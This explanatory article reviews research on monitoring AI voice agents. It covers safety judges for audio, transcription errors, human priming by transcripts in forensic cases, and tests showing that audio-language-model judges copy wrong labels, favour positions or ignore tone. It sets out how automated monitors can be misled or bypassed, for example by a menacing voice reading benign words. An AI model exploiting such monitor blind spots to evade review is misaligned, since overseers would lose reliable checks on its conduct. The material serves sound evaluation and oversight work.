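- It also made Qwen2-Audio less consistent. With text alone, its smallest drop hardly depended on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. With both inputs, it depended heavily on this.
- Audio Flamingo 3 did much worse with sound alone, at 0.154, than with text, at 0.28. Giving it both was no better than text.
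- MERaLiON had its largest drop with sound alone, but ordered severity slightly better from text.

Audio also improved the ranking of severity within particular categories. Adding it to text raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from about 54% to 71% for hate and from 61% to 76% for deception.

Ivry and Watanabe then replaced the perfect transcripts with ones from two versions of Whisper. The larger version got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong, yet LLaMA's smallest drop shrank from 0.457 to 0.282. They suggest that the harm often lies in a few words, so a small error can remove it. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why the drop was about the same (0.288) with the smaller version, which had an error rate of about 5%. Changes to punctuation or to the layout of the turns may have contributed.

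The clearest case for adding audio comes from a further test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which sound helped compensate for faulty transcripts. With perfect transcripts, the model ranked all ten pairs of severity levels correctly, with or without audio. With transcripts from the larger Whisper model, it ranked four pairs correctly from text alone and eight when it also had the audio.

These results need some caution, partly because a second table in the paper gives very different figures for the original audio-language models. For example, Qwen2-Audio's smallest drop with text and sound is 0.231 in the main results but −0.114 in that table, meaning the model scored some unsafe conversations as safer than their original versions. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The benchmark's design also favors text, because GPT-4o made the conversations unsafe by rewriting the words. It therefore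 provides little evidence about an agent who reads an innocent script in a menacing voice.

### The case for transcripts

Even so, the text-only judge's success suggests that a transcript is often enough. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) offers a precise way to put this. Let *A* be the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the answer a reviewer wants. The transcript is sufficient when

$$I(A;Y \mid T) \approx 0$$

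According to the paper, someone who already has the transcript should learn almost nothing more from the audio when answering a factual question or identifying a topic. This should not hold for recognizing emotion or sarcasm, and it depends on the transcript being good enough for the question.

Many of the bank's questions are of the first kind, such as whether the agent stated the price, mentioned the right to cancel, or asked again after the customer refused. A program can search thousands of transcripts for these in minutes and at little cost. If the transcripts include timestamps, the manager can then play the relevant few seconds and catch any substituted or invented words in a quoted line.

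### How losses combine

Suppose that customers sound reluctant in 1,000 calls. Speech recognition and labelling preserve some sign of this in 90% of them, the summary keeps it in 80% of those, and the manager notices it in 70% of the summaries that mention it. These are illustrative numbers, but each step sounds fairly reliable. Together they give

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$$

Of the 1,000 calls, 900 have a usable transcript, 720 have a usable summary, and the manager notices the reluctance in 504. Perfect transcription would raise that last number only to 560. If the manager instead noticed the reluctance in 90% of the calls with usable summaries, it would rise to 648, so the newest software isn't always the best use of money.

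The multiplication is correct only if each percentage is measured on the cases that the previous step preserved. An organization would probably test each step separately, giving the summarizer perfect transcripts and the manager perfect summaries. It could multiply those results only if the steps failed independently. They probably don't, because a faint sign of reluctance is easy to lose at every step, while a shouted refusal is likely to come through all of them.

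For example, suppose half the signs are strong and half are faint. The strong ones survive the three steps 100%, 95% and 90% of the time, respectively, and the faint ones 80%, 65% and 50% of the time. The averages are still 90%, 80% and 70%, but about 56% of cases reach the manager's verdict instead of 50%. Despite this higher overall figure, only 26% of the faint signs get through, compared with 86% of the strong ones. With the same three averages, the overall figure could be anywhere from 40%, if each step loses different cases, to 70%, if the steps' losses overlap as much as possible.

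Correlated errors also make a second recognizer less useful as a check. If two recognizers each invented a "yes" in 1% of calls, both would do so in one call in 10,000 if their errors were independent, and in one in 100 if they always failed on the same calls. The phrases shared by the seven recognizers in HALAS suggest that real systems fall between these extremes. Zolkepli points to one likely cause, that developers have trained several newer recognizers on transcripts written by Whisper. The manager should therefore still play the recording when two programs report that the customer said "yes".

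## How reading a transcript changes what a reviewer hears

A manager who doubts a line in a call summary can play the recording. This check works well when the speech is clear but less well when it is unclear, because the manager has already read what the clip supposedly contains. A suggested wording or context changes what a person then perceives, an effect researchers call priming. Much of the evidence comes from Helen Fraser, a linguist at the University of Melbourne who studies the secret recordings that police use in criminal trials.

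### The crisis call

In 1994 a young New Zealander, David Bain, phoned for help and said he had found his parents and siblings murdered. A jury convicted him of the killings a year later. While digitizing the call for a retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing that nobody had mentioned before. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer had misheard, though they disagreed about what Bain had said, if anything. The court had the four seconds cut from the recording, and the new jury acquitted Bain.

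In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) used the recording to explore what might have happened if the jury had seen the officer's version. They played the call to 190 people and revealed evidence about the case in steps. Partway through, they split the participants at random and suggested the incriminating phrase to only one group. Almost nobody in either group had heard it unprompted. According to Fraser's 2011 summary of the study, about 30% of the primed group then heard it. About half of them still heard it at the end, after learning that the experts had rejected it.

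The other group first encountered the phrase in the full story of the case, as something that all the experts considered wrong. Even so, 14% of them heard it, about the same share as in the primed group at the end. A desire to stay consistent with an earlier answer can't explain the 14%, because they had never committed to the phrase. A warning that a quotation is disputed can therefore suggest the disputed words to someone who has not yet seen them.

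Participants who heard the phrase were also more likely to consider Bain guilty, although they knew he had been acquitted. This is only a correlation, and suspicion may have made the phrase easier to hear. Those who distrusted the caller before anyone had mentioned murder also tended to consider him guilty.

### The "pact" recording

The second recording comes from an Australian murder trial. The defendant had made a pact with the killer, and the verdict depended on whether they had agreed to commit the murder or only to conceal it afterwards. A detective transcribed an extremely indistinct whisper as "at the start we made a pact". The jury convicted the defendant of murder, and he received a 30-year sentence. Fraser reports in *Forensic Transcription* that she examined the audio in 2011 and found that neither its individual sounds nor its rhythm supported the detective's words. By then the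 defendant had used up his appeals, and an application to review the conviction failed because the trial had followed all the proper procedures.

Fraser and Stevenson (2014), in *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, used the recording in two experiments. In one, participants knew nothing about the case. None heard anything like the detective's phrase unprompted, and suggesting the phrase to them had only a weak effect. In the other, participants began with a background story about the case, and a majority then accepted the phrase. Many also relied on it when they judged the defendant's guilt. Fraser points out that this reasoning is circular, because the story made people accept the phrase and the phrase then seemed to confirm the story. A manager who reads three complaints about an agent before playing a call may reason in the same circular way.

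### A made-up phrase

For her next experiment, reported in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2017) used one minute of the "pact" recording. She invented the phrase "Adelaide bank account" because a few syllables vaguely suggested it. First, 76 native English speakers transcribed the minute without help. Almost all of them wrote "money" at one point, but they agreed on little else. One person wrote the full invented phrase, and 19 others wrote "bank account".

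Fraser then asked 37 of the listeners to find the invented phrase, "Adelaide bank account", and the other 39 to find the detective's phrase, "At the start we made a pact". All 37 found the invented phrase where she expected, 25 of them "definitely", but only 11 of the 39 (28%) found the detective's phrase where she expected. Most participants then transcribed the recording again. Of those who had searched for the invented phrase, 80% now wrote it out in full, compared with 23% for the detective's phrase.

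The invented phrase also affected how people heard other parts of the recording. In an earlier passage, 3% of listeners wrote "bank" before any suggestion, but 37% of those who had searched for the Adelaide phrase wrote it.

Asking people to find a phrase implies that it is there, which probably raised these numbers, but a call summary carries the same implication. The gap between the two phrases shows that the words have to fit the sounds at least roughly for people to hear them. Speech recognizers choose likely words that fit the sounds, so many of their mistakes are easy to "hear" and harder for someone checking the transcript to catch.

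### Confidence and accuracy

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, used the crisis call again with 50 students at the Australian National University, most of them taking a course in forensic linguistics. The students listened to the clip first without any suggestion, then with each of two suggested phrases in turn, "I shot the prick" and "I can't breathe", which some experts had tentatively proposed at the retrial. They could replay the clip as often as they liked.

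| Group | First suggestion | Accepted it | Second suggestion | Accepted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 students | "I shot the prick" | About half | "I can't breathe" | 68% |
| 25 students | "I can't breathe" | 84% | "I shot the prick" | About half |

None of the students heard "I shot the prick" before it was suggested. At first, 38% heard no words at all, but this fell to 14% after one suggestion. When "I shot the prick" was the first suggestion, nearly everyone who accepted it was confident of having heard it. Many of them had been just as confident of something else moments earlier, and all but one changed their minds at the next step, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

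One weakness of the experiment is that Fraser and Kinoshita asked whether the caller "might have said" each phrase, so some students may only have meant that it was possible. Fewer students accepted "I can't breathe" when it came second (17 against 21). The researchers suggest that the wrong phrase distracted people from the more plausible one, but such a small difference could easily be chance.

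### How expectation shapes hearing

Speech reaches the ear as a continuous stream of sound, even though we seem to hear separate words. French and Fraser (2018), in *Why “Ad Hoc Experts” Should Not Provide Transcripts of Indistinct Forensic Audio*, explain that this stream often contains too little information to settle which words the speaker used. Listeners fill the gap from context without noticing. This helps in ordinary conversation, where their expectations are usually right. But when an unclear recording fits several wordings, what listeners expect can determine which one they hear. French and Fraser therefore define indistinct audio as audio that people hear differently depending on what they expect, not simply audio that is hard to hear.

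Likelihood ratios can illustrate this, because they multiply the odds a listener starts with. Suppose a customer says "but yeah, no", the software writes "yeah, I know", and reading the transcript leads a manager to favor the software's version by 10 to 1 before pressing play. If the recording is clear and the sound favors the true words by 100 to 1, the manager will then favor the true words by 10 to 1. If the line is bad and the sound favors the true words by only 2 to 1, the manager will still favor the software's version by 5 to 1. A manager with no prior leaning who heard the same bad recording without the transcript would favor the true words by 2 to 1. The numbers are invented and listeners don't consciously calculate, but the example shows why a wrong transcript does little harm when the recording is clear and a lot when it is poor.

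People who learn that a transcript is wrong may still hear its words in the recording. Fraser gives the example of the comedian Peter Kay, who plays the song lyric "just let me state for the record" after suggesting "just let me staple the vicar". Audiences hear the suggested words even though they know the line is absurd. Fraser therefore distinguishes priming from bias, since priming also affects fair-minded people and they can't stop it by trying. Withholding all context doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may then understand nothing.

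### Police transcripts in Australian courts

Australian courts routinely let juries read police transcripts of indistinct recordings. *The development of legal procedures for using a transcript* (Fraser, 2021) traces the practice to three appeals. In *R v Menzies* (1982), a New Zealand case, the jury could not understand some secret recordings even after hearing them twice. The trial judge at first refused to give the jurors a police transcript, but changed his mind after listening with it in front of him and finding it very helpful. The appeal judges approved, reasoning that an officer who had played the tapes repeatedly had become an "ad hoc expert" on them.

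*Butera v DPP* (1987) concerned recordings in several languages. The trial judge had given the jurors written copies of competing English translations, and the High Court of Australia upheld his decision, citing *Menzies* with approval. Under *Butera*, a transcript is an aid to understanding the recording and is not itself evidence of the conversation. Courts later extended this reasoning to police transcripts of English speech. *Eastman v The Queen* (1997) then endorsed procedures in which jurors followed the police version as they listened and heard the experts' alternatives afterwards.

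*Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings* (McMahon and Fraser, 2023) lists the legal safeguards against transcript errors. The defense checks the transcript and tries to agree on a version with the prosecution. If they can't agree, the judge listens to the recording. The judge also tells the jurors that the recording is the evidence, and that they should trust their own ears where it seems to differ from the transcript. These safeguards assume that a careful person can hear a transcript's mistakes while reading it. But the lawyers, the judge and the jurors may all make the same error, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

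A transcript can influence what experts hear, too. Eastman spent 19 years in prison before an inquiry found serious flaws in forensic evidence other than the transcripts, and a jury acquitted him at a retrial in 2018. Preparations for the retrial showed that the police transcripts from his first trial had been substantially misleading. Phonetics experts on both sides of the first trial had found many errors in them, but these experts had produced their own transcripts by editing the police ones, and the police wording had influenced what they heard.

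The safeguards sometimes work, as they did for Bain. Some judges have also become more skeptical. In *DPP v Roberts* (2021), the judge gave "particularly limited weight" to transcripts prepared under police supervision, though he still settled the disputed passages by listening himself. Nobody knows how often bad transcripts lead to wrongful convictions. Fraser told the House of Lords Public Services Committee that the available evidence was mainly anecdotal (*Police transcription*, 2025).

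Reform has been slow. Australian linguistics organizations called for it in 2017, and a group of judges accepted in 2019 that their concerns were valid. In August 2023 a working group set up by the Supreme Court of Victoria was considering the issue. McMahon and Fraser want independent experts to produce a reliable transcript before a trial begins, perhaps through a public service in each state and territory. In Britain, the University of York's *Policy brief explores safe use of speech recognition in policing* (2026) announces recommendations for human oversight of police transcription software.

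### Enhanced audio

Audio engineers can "enhance" a poor recording by reducing the noise. Fraser (2020) argues in *Enhancing Forensic Audio* that this often makes speech more pleasant to listen to without making it easier to understand correctly. In one experiment, she used a clip whose true words she knew. People who heard the enhanced version were more likely to report words than people who heard the original, but they all reported different words, none close to the true ones. More of the people who heard the original realized that they couldn't understand it.

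Enhancement can also strengthen priming. In another experiment, listeners were more likely to accept a plainly wrong transcript when they heard the enhanced recording. Reviewers who clean up a clip before checking a quotation may therefore make the quotation more convincing without making the check more accurate. Fraser was writing about very poor recordings in 2020, and newer software may do better. An organization could test it on recordings whose words it already knows.

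### People checking machine transcripts

The most direct evidence about machine transcripts comes from Harrington's *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, written evidence to the same House of Lords committee. Harrington's group at the University of York asked people to correct errors in transcripts made by speech recognition software. In one transcript, the software had written "Yeah I know" where the speaker had said "But yeah, no", which turned a denial into an acknowledgment. Only 40% of participants corrected this error.

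Harrington considers priming a likely danger in this task, but the 40% figure doesn't show how much of the problem priming caused. Some participants may simply have been inattentive, and a comparison with people who transcribed the same speech from scratch would help separate the two causes. The practical result for the bank is similar either way. If an agent asks for consent and the software transcribes "no" as "I know", a manager who plays the clip may well leave the error in place.

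We can only infer how far the rest of this research applies to AI audio. A voice model's own speech is usually clean, so a reviewer should be able to catch most wrong words in it. The customer's side of the call is riskier, especially where people talk over each other or the line is poor. The recognizers' invented words are a particular worry because they often appear where there is little or no speech, much like the "words" in Bain's breathing.

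Labels for tone may be riskier still, since even a perfect recording doesn't settle whether a voice sounds threatening. A manager who reads the label "calm and friendly" before listening to a call may hear it that way. No experiment seems to have tested how such labels, or AI summaries more generally, change what people hear. In the study by Basu and colleagues, people who saw the software's answer gave better answers than people who only listened, but they may have deferred to the software without hearing the voices differently.

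Fraser's experiments mostly concern suggested words that the recording probably didn't contain. Her results don't show whether a summary that reports no problems makes a reviewer less likely to notice a real threat.

### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is for reviewers to listen and write down a first judgment before reading. This leaves a record, so the bank can see whether a reviewer heard the crucial word only after reading the summary. It doesn't prevent priming, since all of Fraser and Kinoshita's students did this and many then changed their answers. Reviewers should also write out what they hear instead of searching for a quotation. In the Adelaide experiment, 30 people transcribed the clip a second time, all just after reporting that they had found the phrase, and six of them didn't write it out in full.

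Knowing that the software flagged a clip can prime a reviewer even if the clip is unlabeled. The bank could mix flagged clips with ordinary ones so that reviewers don't know which ones were flagged.

Showing a reviewer two rival transcripts is less promising. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, about half the students accepted "I shot the prick" even after hearing the more plausible alternative. Harrington also advises against asking juries to choose between versions, partly because they may favor whichever they see first. It would be better to give each version to a different group of reviewers. If each group accepts its version, the recording is too unclear to show which is right, and the bank should record the words as unknown. This reasoning follows from French and Fraser's definition of indistinct audio, but the procedure would need testing.

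Another option is to use transcribers who know nothing about the case. Harrington describes a recording in which police thought the speakers were discussing quantities of drugs. An independent transcript showed that they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. These transcribers should work from the audio, not the software's draft, or they may repeat the mistake of the experts in *Eastman*. According to Harrington's evidence, expert transcription of indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times the length of the recording, so a ten-minute call would take 10 to 17 hours. Ten disputed seconds would take 10 to 17 minutes, which is reasonable when a serious complaint depends on them.

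Transcribers who know nothing about a recording may also miss words that a little context would make clear. French and Fraser therefore recommend revealing context in stages, a method called linear sequential unmasking. The transcriber first works with as little information as possible and saves the result. Someone else then supplies relevant, reliable facts a few at a time, and the transcriber listens again and documents any changes. At the bank, a reviewer might start with only the clip, then learn that it comes from an insurance call, then get the product names, and finally see the software's transcript.

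This method requires somebody to decide which facts are relevant and reliable, and a reviewer can't unlearn a fact. If the reviewer hears a new word after learning a fact, the record shows when the change happened but not whether it was a correction or a mistake. Using a machine judge instead doesn't avoid the problem, because misleading labels can sway machine judges too.

Unlike a court, the bank can record calls from a script, attach transcripts with deliberate errors, and slip them into its reviewers' ordinary work. The share of these errors that reviewers correct would show how far the bank can rely on its spot-checks, at least for recordings of similar quality.

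## Testing whether a machine judge used the recording

When a machine judge labels the bank's agent "calm and friendly", the manager needs to know whether the verdict came from the agent's voice or from the wording. A verdict is well grounded if it depends on the signal rather than on accompanying text. A text prior is what a model can guess from a question or transcript without using the recording. A tester can change what the model receives and see whether the verdict changes. The model's own explanation of its verdict isn't reliable evidence, because audio-language models also describe sounds that aren't there.

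### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Developers usually validate a machine judge by comparing its verdicts with human ratings. In *AudioJudge* (2026), Manakul, Gan and colleagues had two audio-language models compare spoken answers from pairs of voice systems, then ranked the systems by the verdicts. The rankings closely matched human rankings, with correlations of up to 0.93 on one dataset and 0.91 on another (1 would mean the same order).

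Yet one of the two models, GPT-4o-Audio, did no better than guessing on some simple questions about pairs of clips. It picked the faster speaker 46.9% of the time and correctly said whether two pronunciations of a word matched 46.0% of the time. Human annotators scored 77.8% and 69.5% on these tasks. Joining the clips into a single recording and adding four worked examples raised the model's pronunciation score to 66.5%, but its speaking-rate score to only 55.3%.

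A judge can rank systems well but individual clips badly because its errors average out over many comparisons. If a judge prefers the better of two systems in only 55% of comparisons, it will still rank that system first 99.9% of the time after 1,000 comparisons. Such a judge would help a bank choose between two voice models, but it wouldn't help a manager decide about one call.

The judges may not have needed the voices either. The dataset with the 0.93 correlation consists of written chatbot conversations that Manakul and colleagues converted to speech, and people had rated the content of the written versions. A judge that used only the words could therefore match those ratings. Ratings in the other dataset did depend on tone, accent and sound effects, but a system that handles these well probably also gives better-worded answers.

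Words and tone tend to agree in ordinary speech, too. Suppose they point to the same verdict in 900 of 1,000 calls, and in the other 100 an agent says polite words in a menacing voice. A judge that used only the transcript could agree with human listeners on all 900, or 90% of the calls, and be wrong about the other 100. The bank needs an audio judge for those 100 calls, since Ivry and Watanabe's results suggest that a text-only judge can handle many of the rest.

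### Removing the audio

One way to measure the text prior is to withhold the recording. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight audio-language models multiple-choice questions from three standard benchmarks, with and without the audio. They then calculated a text-prior rate:

$$R_{TP} = \frac{\text{accuracy without audio}}{\text{accuracy with audio}}$$

The models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy on average. Some questions give the answer away, such as one that asks for the source of "the moo sound".

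| Benchmark | Accuracy with audio | Accuracy without audio | Random guessing | Average text-prior rate | Rate after subtracting guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 60.5% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72.1% | 42% |

The text-prior rate exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a model that guesses at random still gets a quarter of the answers right. Without audio, DeSTA-2.5 kept 43% of its MMAU score, but its accuracy was 28.1%, barely above guessing. The last column therefore subtracts the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing them. By this measure, the models could keep between 29% and 45% of their advantage over guessing without any sound. The figure varies a lot by model, reaching 72% for Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAU.

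Foo and colleagues left the audio out completely, whereas some earlier researchers had replaced it with silence. Silence is still an input and can change a model's answers, much as it can make speech recognizers transcribe words that nobody spoke.

This test shows how high a score a model could get without using the recording, but not whether the model used the recording when it had one. A model that can guess "cow" from the word "moo" may still detect the cow in the audio. If the bank's judge gives most calls the same score with and without the sound, that may just be because most agents sound the way their words suggest.

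Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, separate these possibilities better in an experiment on music. For each of 400 recordings, they wrote two captions that used the same words but swapped the instruments, such as "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" and "a distorted piano and a clean guitar". Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, identified the right caption 68.1% of the time with the audio and 64.4% of the time from the text alone. It could do this well from the text because some combinations are more common than others.

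The researchers then split the captions by whether the model's text-only choice had been right, and averaged its accuracy with audio on the two groups:

$$\text{prior-balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{text right}} + A_{\text{text wrong}}\right)$$

A model that ignored the audio and repeated its text-only choices would score 100% where those choices were right and 0% where they were wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. On captions about which instrument played the melody, Qwen2-Audio mostly repeated its text-only choices. It scored 86% where they were right and 42% where they were wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 64%.

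On captions about the character of each instrument's sound, the two figures were 65% and 62%, so the model's answers depended very little on its text-only guess. Yet adding the audio lowered its ordinary accuracy on these captions from 68.2% to 63.9%. Someone who compared only the accuracy with and without audio would have concluded that the model got nothing from the sound.

Cheng and Lerch also removed the text prior, by editing 300 pieces of music into pairs of versions that differed only in which of two instruments entered first. Each caption was true of one version and false of the other. Qwen2-Audio scored 53.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The editing may have made the recordings unusual, since it silenced one instrument for the first five seconds. The bank could apply the same idea to calls that people have already rated, by checking how accurate its judge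 is on those a transcript-only judge gets wrong.

A judge that uses the audio may still use only part of it. Foo and colleagues cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and tested the models on one piece at a time. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly only with audio, it got just 3.0% to 4.2% wrong on every piece. This probably understates how many questions need the whole clip, because a model guessing randomly on five pieces would get at least one right 76% of the time. Still, benchmarks like these provide little evidence about verdicts that depend on a whole call, such as "the agent never raised its voice".

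### Supplying a wrong label

Along with a recording and a question, many organizations give a machine judge other information, such as a transcript, acoustic measurements or another program's label. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether six judges used such labels as hints or copied them.

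The researchers used 240 clips in which actors spoke neutral sentences with one of eight emotions. They first replaced each recording with a written description that contained a transcript, phrases such as "mean pitch is high", and an emotion label from a specialist classifier. GPT-Audio requires sound, so a text version of GPT-4o replaced it in this test. Five of the six judges scored 80%, the same as the classifier. From the audio alone, the six judges had scored between 13% and 68%. A developer who compared the judges with human ratings in this setup would have been measuring the classifier.

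Park and colleagues then gave the judges the recording along with a wrong label. They repeated the test with the language of the speech, using English, French, German and Japanese.

| Judge | Emotion, audio only | Emotion, audio with wrong label | Language, audio only | Language, audio with wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
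| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 38% | 99% | 97% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 0% | 3% | 72% |

Five of the six judges fell to 10% or below on emotion, less than the 12.5% expected from random guessing, although the recording contradicted the label. On language, four judges stayed at 97% or above. Park and colleagues conclude that a judge copies a wrong label unless it can work out the answer from the audio.

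This language test is weak evidence for that explanation, because the judges also had the transcript and could identify the language from it. The explanation is still plausible. Gemini 3 Flash rejected every wrong language label even without the audio. Voxtral could hardly ever name the language from the audio, but it scored 99% when given the transcript and basic details about the speaker.

Another of the team's experiments is more informative, because it paired the recording with a label but not with the written description. The researchers measured the reference-follow rate, which is how often the judge repeats a label that is wrong:

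$$RF = \Pr[\hat{y} = r \mid r \neq y]$$

Here *ŷ* is the judge's answer, *r* the supplied label and *y* the truth. A judge that guessed among *K* possible answers would repeat a given wrong label with probability 1/(*K* − 1), so the team also calculated a version that corrects for chance:

$$\widetilde{RF} = \max\left(0, \frac{RF - \frac{1}{K-1}}{1 - \frac{1}{K-1}}\right)$$

For example, Gemini 3 Flash repeated 68% of the wrong emotion labels when they came before the question. Seven of the eight emotions are wrong for any recording, so chance is 1/7, or about 14%, and the rate corrected for chance is (0.68 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14), or 0.63.

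The label's position made a large difference. GPT-Audio followed 45% of the wrong emotion labels when they came after the question, but 99% when they appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. Five judges followed wrong language labels no more often than chance, wherever the labels appeared. This is better evidence that they used the audio, at least for the judges that could identify languages.

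The exception, Audio Flamingo 3, identified the language correctly 99% of the time from audio alone, but it followed 89% of the wrong language labels in the scoring instructions. A judge that can get the answer from a recording may still follow a label instead when one is available.

When one program labels the caller's emotion and a second program scores the call, both may report that the customer was calm. The manager may take this as two independent assessments when the second program has only copied the first program's label. The bank can check for this by inserting wrong labels into a few dozen calls, in the usual place and wording, and seeing whether the second program repeats them.

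Letting a judge form its verdict before it sees any labels might help, just as human reviewers should listen before they read. Lai and Huang (2026) tried this in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* with 499 strange images and false text describing what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of questions correctly when it received the image and text together. It scored 84.2% when it first described the image without seeing the text and a second step then weighed the description against the text. When the first step also saw the text, the score was 63.7%.

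Much of the improvement thus came from using two steps, and hiding the text added about 20 points. But Kimi-K2.5 did slightly worse when the text was hidden from its first step (58.8% against 64.0%). The size of the problem also depended on which model wrote the false text. On a smaller set of 100 images, with text written by GPT-4o instead of Gemini, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% when given the image and text together.

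### Swapping the order

Organizations often ask a judge to choose the better of two recordings, which creates another shortcut. A judge may favor whichever clip comes first or second. Park and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and measured how often the judge chose the same position:

$$\ell = \Pr[\text{ans}(AB) = \text{ans}(BA)]$$

A judge that always prefers the same recording scores 0, and one that always picks the same position scores 1. Random guessing gives 0.5.

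When one clip was clean and the other noisy, Gemini 3 Flash chose the same position in both orders for only 5% of pairs and picked the clean clip 98% of the time. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position every time on all four tasks, which guaranteed it 50% accuracy because each correct clip appeared once in that position. In the study by Manakul and colleagues, GPT-4o-Audio called the second speaker faster in both orders for 49.2% of pairs, and the first speaker faster in both orders for only 1.1%.

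A judge can pass on one task and fail on another. Audio Flamingo 3 chose the same position in every clean-and-noisy pair, but in only 10% of pairs that contrasted an angry voice with a neutral one. The way the clips are supplied can also affect the result. When Gemini 3 Flash compared speakers, it chose the same position in 17% of cases if the clips were joined into one recording, and in 100% if they were separate files. The bank therefore has to test the exact setup it plans to use.

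The order test can't detect a bias toward a feature of the recording itself, such as its length. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will pick the same clip in either order. Manakul and colleagues found that when people had rated two answers of different lengths as equally good, GPT-4o-Audio preferred the longer one in 49.3% of pairs and the shorter one in 37.9%.

### Keeping the words and changing the voice

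In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) designed a test that a judge can't pass from the words alone. They had speech-synthesis software read each of 189 sentences with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness. For each sentence, they also wrote two voice-assistant replies, one suited to each emotion. The judge received one recording and chose the better reply.

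The two recordings have the same words, so a judge that relies only on the words will prefer the same reply both times. It will be right once and wrong once, and score 50%. Researchers call this a counterfactual audit because it tests what the judge would have decided if only the voice had been different.

Most of the 11 judges scored close to 50%. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 65.3% after the researchers told it to focus only on tone of voice. Without this instruction, it scored 55.2%.

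The researchers then gave the judges both recordings and both replies and asked them to match each reply to its recording. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.0%. Comparing two voices is easier than judging one, but under the standard model of signal detection, that should raise an unbiased judge's score only from 65.3% to about 71%.

The rest of the improvement may come from removing the effect of the judge's preferences between the replies. If one reply reads better, the judge may choose it for both recordings when it gets them separately. In the matching task, it has to assign each reply to a different recording, so a general preference for one reply can't determine the answer. A reviewer of real calls has only one recording of each call, so 65.3% is the more relevant figure.

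Miller and colleagues also separately tested each judge on two component skills, naming the emotion in the recording and choosing a reply after being told the emotion in writing. Gemini 3 Pro picked the right emotion from two options 76.5% of the time and chose the right reply 96.6% of the time when told the emotion. It still failed the full task on 26% of the items where it passed both checks. GPT-4o's main difficulty was recognizing the emotion, which it named correctly only 59.0% of the time.

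These results are limited evidence about grounding because people also found the single sentences hard. Eight human listeners scored between 54% and 100%, with a median of 63%, and the perfect score came from one of the researchers. The "correct" emotion was the one the researchers had asked the software to produce, and some recordings may not have conveyed it clearly. The researchers found similar patterns when they repeated the test with human speech, but they had chosen synthetic voices partly because the human actors often failed to make the emotions clear.

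Their test with longer conversations avoids this weakness. The two conversations in each pair had the same words before the final reply, but the user became frustrated at different points, so the assistant had a different mistake to apologize for. Human listeners chose the right apology about 90% of the time, while no judge scored above 54.5%. The people could also read a transcript as they listened, but giving transcripts to the judges didn't close the gap. When the judges could compare both conversations, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 53.0% to 79.4%.

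The bank could hire actors to read the same sales script in a friendly voice and in a threatening one. If the judge gives both versions nine points, its scores don't provide evidence about this kind of threat. The actors should read several scripts, and people should confirm that they can hear the difference before the judge scores the recordings.

### When a judge doesn't react to a change

Even if people can hear a change to a recording, the judge may not be able to detect it. If its verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the recording, or used it but missed the change. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analyzes this problem for judges of images.

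In their tests, a judge scores a written chain of reasoning about a picture. Suppose the text claims that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, when it is actually red. The researchers edit the picture to make the bar blue, which makes the claim true, and check whether the verdict changes. They also make a harmless change, such as saving the picture in a slightly different form. Their Verdict Grounding Score, or VGS, is the difference between the two rates:

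$$\text{VGS} = \Pr[J(\tilde{X},R) \neq J(X,R)] - \Pr[J(X^{c},R) \neq J(X,R)]$$

*J* is the judge's verdict, *R* the written reasoning, *X* the original picture, *X̃* the version that makes the claim true, and *Xᶜ* the version with a harmless change. A judge that ignores pictures scores 0, and one that always responds correctly scores 1. Subtracting the second rate prevents a judge from getting a high score by changing its verdict at random.

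The researchers also measure an error-detection rate, GEDR, on the original picture. This is how often the judge scores the correct reasoning (*T*) above a version with one false visual claim (*Tᵥ*):

$$\text{GEDR} = \Pr[J(X,T) \succ J(X,T_v)]$$

The two measures are linked under these assumptions:

- The edit makes the false claim true.
- The judge forms one reading of the relevant detail, such as the bar's color, and the picture affects the verdict only through whether this reading matches the claim. Any randomness in the judge is the same for every version of the picture.
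- The correct and false reasoning are equally plausible as text, and the judge scores both by the same rule.
- When the judge misreads the original picture, it never happens to read the false value that the researchers inserted.

Let π₁ be the share of original pictures that the judge reads correctly, and π₂ the share of edited ones. On an original picture, the judge prefers the correct reasoning exactly when it has read the detail correctly, so GEDR equals π₁. The false claim never matches its reading of the original, so the edit changes the verdict exactly when the judge reads the new value correctly. That happens with probability π₂. If Δ is the rate of changes after a harmless edit, VGS equals π₂ − Δ. Therefore

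$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (\text{GEDR} - \text{VGS}) - \Delta$$

The left side is the net share of pictures on which the judge could read the original detail but missed the edit.

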